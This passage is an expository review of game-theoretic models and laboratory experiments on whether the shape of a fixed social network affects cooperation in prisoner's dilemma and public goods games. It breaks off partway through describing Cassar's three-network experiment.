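# Does Network Structure Affect Cooperation? Experiments on Fixed Networks

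## Fixed networks, social dilemmas and what the experiments compare

In a social dilemma, each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off when nobody cooperates than when everybody does. Experiments on fixed networks put people in such a dilemma for many rounds. The experimenter assigns each player a place on a network, and players interact only with their neighbours, the people they are linked to. Players cannot add or cut links. The experimenter can then run the same game on a network of a different shape and see whether people cooperate more or less. Many mathematical models predict large differences between shapes, but most experiments have found small differences or none, and researchers still disagree about why.

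### The games

The usual game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the "reward". If both defect, each gets P, the "punishment". If only one defects, the defector gets T, the "temptation", and the cooperator gets S, the "sucker" payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the argument for defecting. Defecting earns T rather than R if the other player cooperates, and P rather than S if the other player defects, so it is better either way. But two players who reason like this get P each when they could have had R. Some definitions also require R to be at least (T + S)/2, so that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

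Network researchers often prefer the simpler donation game, which *Targeted Cooperative Actions Shape Social Networks* (2016) treats as a particular case of the prisoner's dilemma. A cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b, and a defector does nothing. The four payoffs are then T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and a higher benefit-to-cost ratio b/c makes cooperation more worthwhile for the pair. Not every prisoner's dilemma fits this form. The survey *Networks in the laboratory* (Choi, Gallo and Kariv, 2015) describes one large study with T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0. In that study, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 3 points against a cooperator and by nothing against a defector, so there is no single cost c.

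On a network, each player plays with all neighbours at once and adds up the results. Suppose a player has two neighbours and can cooperate by giving up 1 point per neighbour so that each neighbour gets 3. A cooperator then gives up 2 points in total, and all players get 3 points from each neighbour who cooperates, whether or not they cooperate themselves.

| Neighbours who cooperate | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
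|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 |
| One | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 |

The dilemma is that in every row the defector earns 2 points more than the cooperator, which is the cost of cooperating. Across rows, however, a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours earns 4, while a defector earns 3 with one cooperating neighbour and 0 with none. Cooperators could therefore out-earn defectors on average if they mostly had each other for neighbours, even though any one of them would earn more that round by defecting. Theories in which networks help cooperation build on this potential advantage.

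The example also assumes that a player makes one choice per round and that it applies to every neighbour. Most of the experiments work this way. In *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation* (2014), by Rand, Nowak and colleagues, players could give up 10 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 20, 40 or 60 points, but they could not help one neighbour while refusing another. In a two-person repeated game, a player who answers defection with defection hurts only the defector. In the example, a network player with one cooperating and one defecting neighbour can only withdraw help from both, and each then loses 3 points. For this reason Rand and colleagues regard their game as closer to a repeated public goods game than to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

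In a public goods game, players choose how much to put into a common pool instead of choosing between two actions. The experimenter multiplies the pool and shares it out equally, whoever paid in. Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, adapted this to networks by making the good local, so that a contribution benefits only the contributor and the contributor's neighbours. Player i's payoff in a round is

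$$\pi_i = e - c_i + \frac{a}{k+1}\sum_{j \in \Gamma(i)} c_j$$

Here e is the endowment (10 points a round in their experiment), c_i is what player i contributes, a is the multiplier, k is the number of neighbours, and Γ(i) is the set containing player i and those neighbours. The game is a social dilemma when a lies between 1 and k + 1, because each point contributed returns less than a point to the contributor but more than a point to the neighbourhood as a whole.

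With k = 5 and, for illustration, a = 2, each point contributed gives the contributor and each of the five neighbours a third of a point. Someone who keeps the whole endowment while all five neighbours contribute theirs earns about 26.7. Everyone earns 20 if all contribute everything and 10 if nobody contributes, and a lone contributor earns about 3.3. These payoffs rank in the same order as T, R, P and S.

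### The networks

Researchers describe a network's shape with a few measures. A player's degree, k, is the number of neighbours they have. The clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of a player's neighbours who are also neighbours of each other, averaged over players. Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two players, averaged over pairs, and the diameter is the longest of those shortest routes. Unlike degree and clustering, which concern a player's immediate surroundings, path length and diameter depend on the whole network.

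In a circle network, each player is linked to the nearest k/2 players on each side. A player with four neighbours has six pairs of neighbours, three of which are linked, so the clustering coefficient is 0.5. *The structure and function of complex networks* (Newman, 2003) gives the general formula, which is 3(k − 2)/(4(k − 1)) in terms of the degree k. Path length on a large circle of n players is about n/(2k). A clique is a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else, so clustering and path length both equal 1. Experiments usually divide their players into several separate cliques, so nothing that happens in one can affect another.

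A random regular network gives each of n players the same number of neighbours, k, but draws them at random. Two neighbours of the same player are seldom linked to each other, so clustering is low, at roughly k/n. Paths between players are short because the links connect all parts of the network. A small-world network lies between the circle and the random network. Researchers usually build one by starting with a circle and moving one end of a few links to randomly chosen players.

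Moving a few links is enough to shorten paths while leaving clustering almost unchanged. A circle of 1,000 players with ten neighbours each has a clustering coefficient of 0.67 and a path length of about 50, compared with about 0.01 and 3 for a random network of the same size and degree. Moving 1 per cent of the circle's links creates some fifty shortcuts, which bring distant parts of the ring within a few steps of each other. By the formula Newman reports, clustering is multiplied by (1 − 0.01)³, a fall of about 3 per cent. According to Kosfeld's *Economic Networks in the Laboratory* (2004), interaction resembles that in a closed group when clustering is high, and behaviour can spread more easily when paths are short.

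A lattice is a grid, usually with its edges wrapped around so that nobody sits on a border. Each player's neighbours are the players on the four nearest squares or on all eight surrounding squares. The four-neighbour lattice has no clustering, because none of the four squares share a side. The eight-neighbour lattice has a clustering coefficient of 0.43.

In scale-free networks, unlike all of these, players have very unequal numbers of neighbours. Most have a few, and a handful of hubs have a great many. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks* defines these networks as ones where the share of players with degree k, meaning k neighbours, follows a power law for large k. With an exponent of 3, a common value in models, players with twice the degree are one-eighth as common. A hub who makes the same choice with every neighbour has far more at stake than a player with few neighbours.

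The word "clustering" causes confusion throughout this literature. Rand and colleagues use it to mean that cooperators end up next to other cooperators, whereas the clustering coefficient depends only on the links in the network. In a circle where each person has two neighbours, the clustering coefficient is zero, but cooperators can still sit in one unbroken row. A better word for this grouping of cooperators is assortment, which is the share of cooperators among a cooperator's neighbours minus the share among a defector's neighbours.

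### What the experiments compare

Experiments on network structure and cooperation address at least three questions, which people often treat as a single question. Answering one of them does not settle the others.

One question is whether some fixed network shapes produce more cooperation than others when every player has the same number of neighbours. Suri and Watts designed five networks to test this, each with 24 players who had five neighbours each. They started with four separate cliques and swapped links between them step by step to make the networks more open.

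| Network | Clustering | Path length | Diameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four cliques | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |
| Paired cliques | 0.80 | 1.81 | infinite |
| Ring of near-cliques | 0.60 | 2.54 | 5 |
| Small-world | 0.41 | 2.23 | 4 |
| Random regular | 0.09 | 2.01 | 3 |

(An infinite diameter means that some players have no route to each other. The path lengths for those two networks are averages within the connected parts.)

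These networks look identical to a player, who always sees five other people and what they contributed. Structure can therefore matter only through what those neighbours experience in turn, and Suri and Watts distinguish two ways this might happen. Both start from conditional cooperation, the tendency to cooperate more when one's neighbours cooperated more in the previous round. The first is reinforcement, which depends on clustering. A player's neighbours in a clustered network also respond to one another, so they may keep each other cooperating. Second, cooperation might spread from a player to a neighbour, then to the neighbour's neighbour and onwards, in which case longer-range features such as path length should matter too. Either process can lower cooperation as well as raise it, because conditional cooperators cooperate less when their neighbours do.

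Simulations can separate the effects of shape and degree on a larger scale. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) compares a 100 × 100 lattice with a random regular network. Both have 10,000 players with eight neighbours each, so any difference in outcome must come from how the links are arranged.

Rand and colleagues tested whether people cooperate more with fixed neighbours than with neighbours who change every round. Some groups kept the same places on a ring, while others were reshuffled before each round and told about it. The ring and the degree stayed the same. Shuffling breaks up clusters of cooperators, as intended, but it also ends every relationship after one round, so players cannot reward cooperation or punish defection from the round before. A gap between fixed and shuffled groups could therefore come from clusters, from ordinary reciprocity between people who keep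 meeting, or from both. The comparison also doesn't test whether a ring is better than a lattice.

Networks can also differ in their overall size or in the size of each player's neighbourhood, and experimenters can change either without meaning to. Kosfeld describes an experiment by Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel that compared a circle of 18 people with isolated groups of five. Each player has four neighbours in both, but clustering doubles from 0.5 in the circle to 1 in the groups, and the number of people whose choices can eventually affect a given player drops from 17 to 4. Choi and colleagues raise the same problem about some experiments on coordination games, which held the number of neighbours constant but let the size of the network vary.

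Whether the number of neighbours should matter depends on whether people respond to the number of neighbours who cooperate or to the share. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) compares the two rules in a model that uses behaviour measured in a cooperation experiment. If people respond to the number, the model's approximate formula gives 33 per cent cooperation with an average of four neighbours and 35 per cent with eight, and cooperation keeps rising as the network gets denser. If they respond to the share, the prediction is about 35 per cent at any density. In a network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the number and the share rise together, so the data can fit both rules.

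### Why experimenters impose the network

Cooperation and social ties are also correlated outside the laboratory. In *Social networks and cooperation in hunter-gatherers*, Apicella, Marlowe and colleagues (2012) had Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania make donations in a public goods game. Donations varied much more between camps than within them. The network may shape cooperation, but the same pattern would appear if generous people sought out generous company, or if people in the same camp shared circumstances that made them generous.

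Field data rarely show which of these explanations is right. People pick their ties and keep changing them, and the traits that make someone cooperative may also determine whom they know. Gallo, Lee and colleagues (2023) say in *Cooperation and Cognition in Social Networks* that a large body of field studies struggles to establish cause and effect because network structure is hard to separate from unobserved personal characteristics. Complete records of who knows whom are also scarce. Randomly assigning people to positions on an imposed network separates structure from personal characteristics, because cooperative people are then no more likely to land in one position, or on one network, than another.

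Fixing the links also limits what an experiment can show. Choi and colleagues point out that when people choose their partners, cooperators will probably link up with cooperators, and this alone could produce an association between cooperation and the shape of the network. An experiment with fixed links excludes that process. It tests whether the arrangement of links has an effect of its own, which is a narrower question than whether networks matter for cooperation in everyday life.

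### Three views

One view is that structure is decisive because a fixed network lets cooperators gather next to one another and gain mainly from each other's help, so the network's shape largely determines whether cooperation survives. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues (2012) argue in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* that structure is irrelevant because the way people actually make their choices cancels the advantage that the models predict, and cooperation settles at the same level on any network. Rand and colleagues support a third view, that a fixed network sustains cooperation only when the benefit-to-cost ratio is greater than the number of neighbours.

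## The view that structure is decisive: models of imitation on networks

The case for structure being decisive comes mainly from evolutionary models. Each player in these models always cooperates or always defects, until they copy a neighbour who is earning well. They do not plan, reciprocate or remember. If everyone interacts with everyone, defectors earn more than cooperators, and copying spreads defection until no cooperators remain. On a network, players copy only their neighbours, so cooperators tend to end up next to the players who copied them. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) describes the result on a lattice, where cooperators form compact clusters and defectors cannot exploit the cooperators inside them. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) calls this network reciprocity and lists it among five mechanisms that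 allow cooperation to evolve.

### Clusters on a lattice

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known model in 1992. They put one player on each square of a lattice, with the eight surrounding squares as neighbours. Two cooperators each earn R = 1, a defector who meets a cooperator earns a temptation T greater than 1, and all other payoffs are 0. (Nowak and May write b for the temptation, which is not the benefit b of the donation game.) In each round, players play the game with every neighbour. They then all switch at the same time to the choice made by whoever earned the highest total among themselves and their neighbours. Chance plays no part after the starting positions are set.

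A lone cooperator earns nothing and disappears after one round, so cooperators can survive only in groups. Players along a long straight border between cooperators and defectors have five neighbours of their own kind and three of the other.

| Player | Cooperating neighbours | Earnings | If T = 1.5 | If T = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator one row behind the border | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator on the border | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
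| Defector on the border | 3 | 3T | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Defector one row behind the border | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At T = 1.5, defectors on the border earn 4.5 while the cooperators opposite earn 5, so the whole front row of defectors switches to cooperation. At T = 1.8, the defectors earn more than the cooperators opposite and keep defecting. The cooperators on the border don't switch either, because their highest-earning neighbours are the cooperators behind them, who earn 8. The border therefore moves into the defectors' territory when T is below 5/3 and otherwise stays where it is.

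Defectors do better at corners. A defector at the corner of a large square block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5T. The cooperators around that corner have cooperating neighbours who earn 8, so they switch to defection only if T is above 8/5. In *Spatial Games* (2006), Nowak combines the two conditions. Only clusters of cooperators can keep growing when T is below 8/5, and only clusters of defectors can when T is above 5/3. In the narrow range between, both kinds keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and about 30 per cent of players cooperate from almost any starting position.

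In the original version, players also play against themselves, which gives every cooperator one extra point and moves the range of T to between 1.8 and 2, with about 32 per cent cooperating. The textbook chapter *Spatial interactions on a grid* reproduces this result with T = 1.85. According to May's *Necessity and Chance*, cooperators and defectors also coexist over a broad range of T when players are positioned irregularly, when lower earners sometimes win, or when players update one at a time.

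These payoffs make the dilemma mild, because a player facing a defector earns the same by cooperating as by defecting. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) systematically compared spatial and well-mixed populations across many payoffs and found that space promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma for "a small but important parameter range". Even so, the model established that a network alone could sustain cooperation among players with no memory and no strategy.

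### The benefit-to-cost rule

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, gave chance a much larger role and derived a formula. Their players play the donation game with all their neighbours. At each step one randomly chosen player dies, and the neighbours compete to fill the empty place. This represents a person dropping their behaviour and copying a neighbour. Each neighbour's chance of winning is proportional to their fitness, which is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w is the strength of selection.

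The formula holds for weak selection, meaning that w is close to zero. In the simulations by Ohtsuki and colleagues, w was 0.01, so a neighbour who earned 10 points had a fitness of 1.09 and one who earned nothing had 0.99. The high earner was only about 10 per cent more likely to win. They justify weak selection by arguing that the game is just one of many things that affect success.

The next question is how likely a single cooperator is to take over a population of N players. If payoffs made no difference, the probability would be 1/N. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that. This criterion concerns which behaviour eventually wins, and does not predict how many people will cooperate in round 15 or round 50 of an experiment.

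The derivation begins with how many cooperating neighbours each kind of player has. Write q(C|C) for the chance that a given neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q(C|D) for the same chance for a defector's neighbour. When a cooperator takes over a defector's place, the network gains one pair of neighbouring cooperators for certain, because the newcomer sits next to the player they copied. It gains another (k − 1)q(C|D) pairs on average from the other k − 1 neighbours. When a defector takes over a cooperator's place, the network loses (k − 1)q(C|C) pairs on average. Under weak selection the two events are about equally common, so the number of pairs settles where gains match losses:

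$$1 + (k-1)\,q(C|D) = (k-1)\,q(C|C)$$

If one neighbour is left out of the count, then, a cooperator has on average exactly one more cooperating neighbour than a defector. Assortment, the difference between cooperators' and defectors' average shares of cooperating neighbours, is 1/(k − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. This is a third with four neighbours and a fifth with six.

Now suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Its last occupant treated them both alike, so that neighbour cancels out. The cooperator gets one extra benefit b from the other neighbours but pays c for each of k neighbours. The difference in their payoffs is

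$$b(k-1)\,[q(C|C) - q(C|D)] - ck = b - ck$$

The cooperator comes out ahead when b/c > k. With four neighbours (k = 4) and a cost of 1 (c = 1), a benefit of 5 puts the cooperator ahead by 1, while a benefit of 3 leaves them behind by 1. More neighbours make cooperation harder because the total cost rises with each neighbour, while the cooperator still has only one more cooperating neighbour than the defector.

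The derivation ignores loops in the network and assumes that N is much larger than k, so Ohtsuki and colleagues checked the rule with a million simulated runs per setting. They used circles, lattices, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks, with 100 or 500 players. The rule was necessary but not quite sufficient. It fitted better with 500 players, and worst on networks where players had unequal numbers of neighbours, averaging ten. Ohtsuki and colleagues also proposed an experiment in which people play a non-repeated prisoner's dilemma on a given network, and predicted more cooperation where people have fewer neighbours.

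### Other payoffs, small networks and cliques

Many experiments use payoffs that don't reduce to a cost and a benefit. For any prisoner's dilemma, the calculations by Ohtsuki and colleagues imply that a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector if

$$(k+1)R + (k-1)S > (k-1)T + (k+1)P$$

Collecting the terms in k gives k(R + S − P − T) > P + S − R − T. The bracket is negative in a prisoner's dilemma, because T > R and P > S, so dividing by it reverses the inequality:

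$$Q^* = \frac{P+S-R-T}{R+S-P-T} > k$$

With the donation game's payoffs (T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c), the numerator is −2b and the denominator is −2c, so Q* = b/c. With T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0, Q* is 17/3, or about 5.7, so the rule predicts that cooperation will succeed with five neighbours but not with six.

Experimental networks are small, and the rule needs a correction for that. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, give the exact weak-selection threshold for a connected network of N players with k neighbours each:

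$$\left(\frac{b}{c}\right)^* = \frac{N-2}{N/k-2}$$

| Neighbours (k) | N = 20 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.04 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 4.26 | 4.02 |
| 6 | 13.50 | 6.68 | 6.06 |
| 8 | 36.00 | 9.33 | 8.11 |

In large networks the threshold is close to k. In a group of 20 it rises steeply as k increases, and no benefit is large enough to meet it once players have half the group or more as neighbours.

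In a clique, the extreme case, k = N − 1 and the threshold is −(N − 1), or −2 for a triangle. A negative threshold means that selection does not favour cooperation at any positive benefit. This happens because everyone in a clique has the same potential helpers. If m members cooperate, each defector receives m benefits at no cost, while each cooperator receives m − 1 benefits and bears the cost of helping every other member.

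Clustering and path length do not appear in the formula, so a circle, a lattice and a random regular network with the same N and k all have the same threshold. Among connected networks with equal degrees, the threshold depends only on how many neighbours people have and how large the network is, although people often cite this theory as showing that the shape of a network matters. If an experiment compares a circle with a small-world network of the same size and degree, the rule predicts no difference in threshold.

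However, the strength of ties can matter a lot. Suppose each player in a large network has five neighbours, and one of those ties carries ten times the weight of each of the others, both for payoffs and for copying. The threshold then falls from 5 to about 1.9, according to a formula that Allen and colleagues derive, because players joined by a strong tie mostly help and copy each other. Experiments on fixed networks usually give all ties the same weight.

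### Why hubs were expected to help

Researchers had especially high hopes for scale-free networks because of their hubs. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco proposed these networks in 2005 as a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006) summarises later simulations in which unequal numbers of connections significantly increased the survival of cooperation under strong selection, where payoffs alone determine fitness.

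Hubs play many games at once and so tend to earn more than their neighbours, who then copy them. This copying raises a hub's earnings if it cooperates and lowers them if it defects. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, half of whom cooperate, with b = 3 and c = 1. A cooperating hub earns 30 − 20 = 10 points. A defecting neighbour with only two links can earn at most 6, so it is likely to copy the hub. If all 20 neighbours come to cooperate, the hub earns 40. A defecting hub earns 30 points at first, but nothing once all its neighbours have copied it.

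This argument works only if hubs earn more in total. In their main analysis, Allen and colleagues use a player's average payoff per neighbour, which removes that advantage, and their results under weak selection are much less favourable to cooperation. A star, where one hub is everyone else's only neighbour, never supports cooperation. The outer players all receive the same help from the hub, so one who cooperates earns less than one who does not. But joining two large stars at their hubs lowers the threshold from infinity to 2.5. When many stars are joined so that every hub is linked to every other, the threshold is 1.5, which is less than the average degree of 2.

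Allen and colleagues also computed thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 players. Cooperation could succeed at some benefit-to-cost ratio on 71 per cent of them, and all of those thresholds were above the average degree. Thresholds varied widely among networks with the same average degree, and even the full list of players' degrees did not determine the outcome. Details of shape thus matter much more when people have unequal numbers of neighbours than when they all have the same number. Scale-free networks are therefore more likely to show an effect of shape, but hubs help cooperation in some models and not in others.

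### Random changes of strategy

In all these models, cooperators have cooperating neighbours because one player copied another. Players who change behaviour for no apparent reason make neighbours less alike. A cooperator inside a cluster may suddenly defect and exploit the surrounding cooperators, who may then copy the defector. If everyone chooses at random every time, neighbours are no more alike than strangers, and no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation.

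Even a low rate of random change raises the required benefit-to-cost ratio. Rand and colleagues report that if players change strategy spontaneously 5.1 per cent of the time, the ratio rises from 2 to 3.35 with two neighbours and from 4 to 4.99 with four. An experiment could therefore satisfy b/c > k and still have too low a ratio for the way its players behave.

### Reinforcement among conditional cooperators

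Suri and Watts's argument that conditional cooperators in a clustered network may reinforce one another's cooperation does not depend on anyone copying high earners.

Suppose everyone has five neighbours and cooperates if at least three of them cooperated in the previous round. At the start, one player and all five neighbours cooperate, and everyone else defects. If these six form a clique, each sees five cooperators, and all six cooperate indefinitely. If the five neighbours have no links to one another, each sees only one cooperator, the player in the middle, and defects in the next round. The player in the middle defects one round later.

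But the same example works against cooperation if the two behaviours are swapped. Six defectors in a clique keep defecting forever, while six defectors in an unclustered network of cooperators soon return to cooperation because the outer five each have four cooperating neighbours. Clustering therefore preserves whatever behaviour a group already has. It should make groups differ more, but it raises average cooperation only if more groups start above the tipping point than below it.

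The effect also depends on a tipping point. If a player's chance of cooperating instead rises linearly with the share of neighbours who cooperated, and everyone has the same number of neighbours, expected cooperation follows the same path on a clique, a circle and a random network. This is because the average of those shares equals the overall cooperation rate. For clustering to matter, conditional cooperators must respond more strongly to some changes in their neighbours' behaviour than to others.

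Repeated-game theory gives a stronger reason to expect cooperation in cliques, this time among players who do look ahead. Suppose everyone in a clique cooperates until someone defects and then defects for good, and let δ be the probability of another round. Cooperating earns k(b − c) in every round, while defecting earns kb once and nothing afterwards. Cooperation is worthwhile if

$$\frac{k(b-c)}{1-\delta} \geq kb, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad \delta \geq \frac{c}{b}$$

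When b/c = 3, a one-in-three chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation in a clique of any size. Everyone sees a defection at the same time, so no one gains by continuing to cooperate alone, and the threat to stop cooperating is credible.

On a circle with two neighbours each, the threat of punishment is weaker. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, one neighbour has defected for good, and the other will keep cooperating as long as the player does. Tolerating the defector earns 3 − 2 = 1 point a round. Punishing the defector means defecting on the innocent neighbour too, which earns 3 points now and nothing later. If δ is above 2/3, the player does better by tolerating the defector, so a patient player may not punish. Cliques are therefore arguably the best network for players who reciprocate, although they are the worst possible one in the imitation models.

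### Objections from within theory

The most serious theoretical problem is that small changes to how players update their strategies can remove the benefit of a network. Ohtsuki and colleagues analysed three rules that give almost the same results in a population without structure.

| Update rule | What happens at each step | When selection favours cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death–birth | A random player drops their behaviour and copies a neighbour, with higher earners more likely to win | b/c > k |
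| Imitation | As above, but the player may also keep their own behaviour, depending on what they earn | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth–death | A player, more likely a high earner, passes their behaviour to a random neighbour | Never |

Under the imitation rule, defectors at the edge of a cluster take their own high payoffs into account, so they are slower to change. With two neighbours, this doubles the required ratio from 2 to 4. Under birth–death updating, a cooperator competes with a defector who is a direct neighbour. Among their other neighbours, the cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector has, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. The two therefore receive equal help, and only the cooperator pays to give it. It is hard to say in advance which rule best describes how a person in a laboratory behaves, and the predictions range from a modest threshold for cooperation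 to no cooperation at all.

The outcome also depends on how strongly payoffs affect copying. In Nowak and May's game, Q* is (T + 1)/(T − 1), so with eight neighbours the weak-selection rule requires T to be below 9/7, or about 1.29. Yet clusters of cooperators on their lattice keep growing until T reaches 5/3. The two models of imitation therefore give different predictions for T between 9/7 and 5/3, which is most of the interesting range.

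Network structure has no effect on cooperation if players ignore what others earn. If players copy a random neighbour, expected cooperation stays at its starting level on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. If they choose whatever would have earned them most against their neighbours' last choices, they defect on every network, because defection always earns more in a single round. The view that structure is decisive therefore depends on people imitating high earners, which experiments can test.

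Network structure can also inhibit cooperation. In the snowdrift game, mutual defection is the worst outcome, so a player whose partner defects does better to cooperate. Cooperators and defectors coexist in a well-mixed population because whichever behaviour is rarer pays more. Cooperators have the greatest advantage over defectors when their neighbours defect, but clustering puts cooperators next to one another. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in this game. Carlos Roca, José Cuesta and Angel Sánchez found in 2009 that the effect of structure varies greatly with the game and the update rule. The snowdrift result doesn't predict what most experiments on fixed networks should find, because they use a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game, but it does show that networks don't help cooperation in every game.

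Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, extended the death–birth model to games among several players at once. Their approximations suggest that, in a large class of these games, networks promote cooperation more than unstructured populations do. Simulations on circles and random regular networks supported this.

### When topology stops mattering

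Theorists have also looked for when the shape of a network stops making a difference. Erovenko and Broom (2024), in *The evolution of cooperation in a mobile population on random networks*, simulated 50 players who each have a home on a network but can move along its links. Players tend to stay in groups where cooperators are the majority and leave groups where defectors are. They play a public goods game with whoever is in the same place, and lose some of their payoff each time they move. After ten rounds they return home, and successful players replace others nearby.

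On networks with few links, the results depended on the network's shape. When changes between cooperation and defection were rare and the movement cost was high, selection favoured defectors on a circle and on a star. On a complete network, where every place is linked to every other, defectors could not displace a population of cooperators at any movement cost. As Erovenko and Broom added links, other networks began to behave like the complete one. Random regular networks did so once each player had six neighbours, and random and scale-free networks once players had about ten on average. Small-world networks, with the average fixed at six, never quite behaved like the complete network.

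Cooperation did best on the complete network in this model, the opposite of the benefit-to-cost rule's prediction. This is because players who can leave defectors find cooperators more easily when every location is close by. The figure of six to ten neighbours therefore does not apply to experiments on fixed networks, where players cannot leave their neighbours.

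## Experiments on circles, cliques and small-world networks

The three best-known experiments on small networks put about 20 people on a network at a time, usually with four or five neighbours each, and got different results. Oliver Kirchkamp and Rosemarie Nagel found that people cooperated less on some circles than in closed groups. Alessandra Cassar found the least cooperation on a small-world network. Suri and Watts compared five networks and found no significant difference in cooperation. Later papers often treat the three experiments as a single result. *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* cites all three in support of its finding that spatial structure did not raise cooperation, and *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (2018) describes the smaller experiments as consistent with larger ones.

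### Circles and closed groups

Kirchkamp and Nagel wanted to test a prediction that Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked published in 1998, that imitation can keep cooperation alive when people interact only with those near them. For illustration, suppose people play a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1 on a circle where everyone has two neighbours on each side. Players copy whoever earned the most among themselves and their neighbours. If four or more cooperators sit in a row, the first defector beyond the end of the row has two cooperating neighbours and earns 10. The last cooperator in the row earns only 6, but the cooperator one place further in has three cooperating neighbours and earns 11. That player is also the defector's neighbour, so the defector copies them and starts to cooperate. The row therefore grows by one player at each end.

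In a closed group of five, the same imitation rule destroys cooperation, because a defector always earns 9 points more than a cooperator. The defector keeps the 4 points a cooperator gives up and gains 5 from having one more cooperating neighbour. If players imitate, cooperation should therefore be higher on the circle, even though each player has four neighbours in both cases.

In the early version of the experiment that Kosfeld describes, from 2001, people played for 80 rounds on a circle of 18 or in isolated groups of five. After each round they saw what every neighbour had chosen and earned, so they could copy the most successful one. About 30 per cent cooperated at first on both networks. Contrary to the prediction, cooperation then fell below 5 per cent on the circle but stayed near its starting level in the groups.

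Kirchkamp and Nagel looked for the reason in how people learned. In *No imitation* (2003), they estimated a learning model that uses each player's record of choices to measure how strongly imitation, reinforcement and reciprocity affected the next choice. Reinforcement here means repeating choices that earned the player a good payoff, regardless of what others earned. (Suri and Watts use the same word for neighbours who keep one another cooperating.) Kirchkamp and Nagel also varied what players could find out, which helps to separate the influences because people can copy a successful neighbour only if they can see who is successful. Imitation was often negligible, and people learned mainly from their own payoffs.

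If people don't copy high earners, cooperation can't spread from a row of cooperators to the defectors beside it. This explains why the circle didn't have its predicted advantage, but not why the groups did better. Defecting earns more in any single round on both networks, so people who learn from their own payoffs should gradually come to defect on both. But Kosfeld reports that cooperating raised a player's own earnings in the groups and not on the circle, which helps explain the difference. This was apparently because people in groups were more inclined to answer cooperation with cooperation.

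Kosfeld leaves open why people reciprocated more in groups. Kirchkamp and Nagel suggested strategic reasoning, and in *Local and Group Interaction in Prisoners' Dilemmas* (2000) they partly attribute the difference to how people used cooperation as a signal. A mechanical explanation is also possible. Suppose everyone's chance of cooperating rises in proportion to the share of neighbours who cooperated in the previous round. When one player cooperates, the four neighbours become more likely to cooperate, by the same amount on either network, and then influence their own neighbours. In a closed group, those people are all neighbours of the first player too, so the first player benefits when they cooperate. On the circle, each of the four has three other neighbours, and on average half of these never interact with the first player, so half of the second wave of cooperation goes to strangers.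 Cooperating therefore brings a better return in the group even if people respond to their neighbours in exactly the same way on both networks, and people who learn from their own payoffs could pick this up over 80 rounds.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of clustering from the effect of the number of people who can affect one another. Closed groups also do not reliably sustain cooperation. Kosfeld describes a preliminary study in which Arno Riedl and Aljaž Ule had six people play 60 rounds on a complete fixed network. At least half cooperated at the start, but cooperation then declined.

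The published article, *Naive learning and cooperation in network experiments* (Kirchkamp and Nagel, 2007), has a more qualified conclusion than the early working paper. Kirchkamp and Nagel compared neighbourhoods of different size and structure. They note that imitation predicts more cooperation in spatial structures whether or not the neighbourhoods are the same size, so a difference in size cannot explain a failure of the prediction. They conclude that imitation may be negligible and that with some neighbourhoods "even the opposite may hold". Their intermediate working paper, *Reinforcement, repeated games, and local interaction*, is more direct, reporting "either the opposite or no difference" where theory suggests more cooperation in spatial structures.

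Later authors mostly remember Kirchkamp and Nagel's 2007 article for finding no difference. Gallo and colleagues cite it for finding no substantial differences across circles of different sizes. Choi and colleagues describe it as comparing networks where everyone has four neighbours with networks of two or three separate cliques, and give its main finding as no effect of network structure. Both summaries fit some of the article's comparisons but leave out the reversal. The article is good evidence against the claim that local interaction helps people cooperate, but weaker evidence that structure makes no difference, since structure did affect cooperation in some of its comparisons.

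### Cassar's three networks

A circle and a set of closed groups differ in several ways at once. Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, instead compared three connected networks that each had 18 players and the same number of links, with four neighbours per player on average. The three were a circle (the "local" network), a small-world network and a random network. Every player on the circle had exactly four neighbours, but on the other two networks some had more and some fewer.

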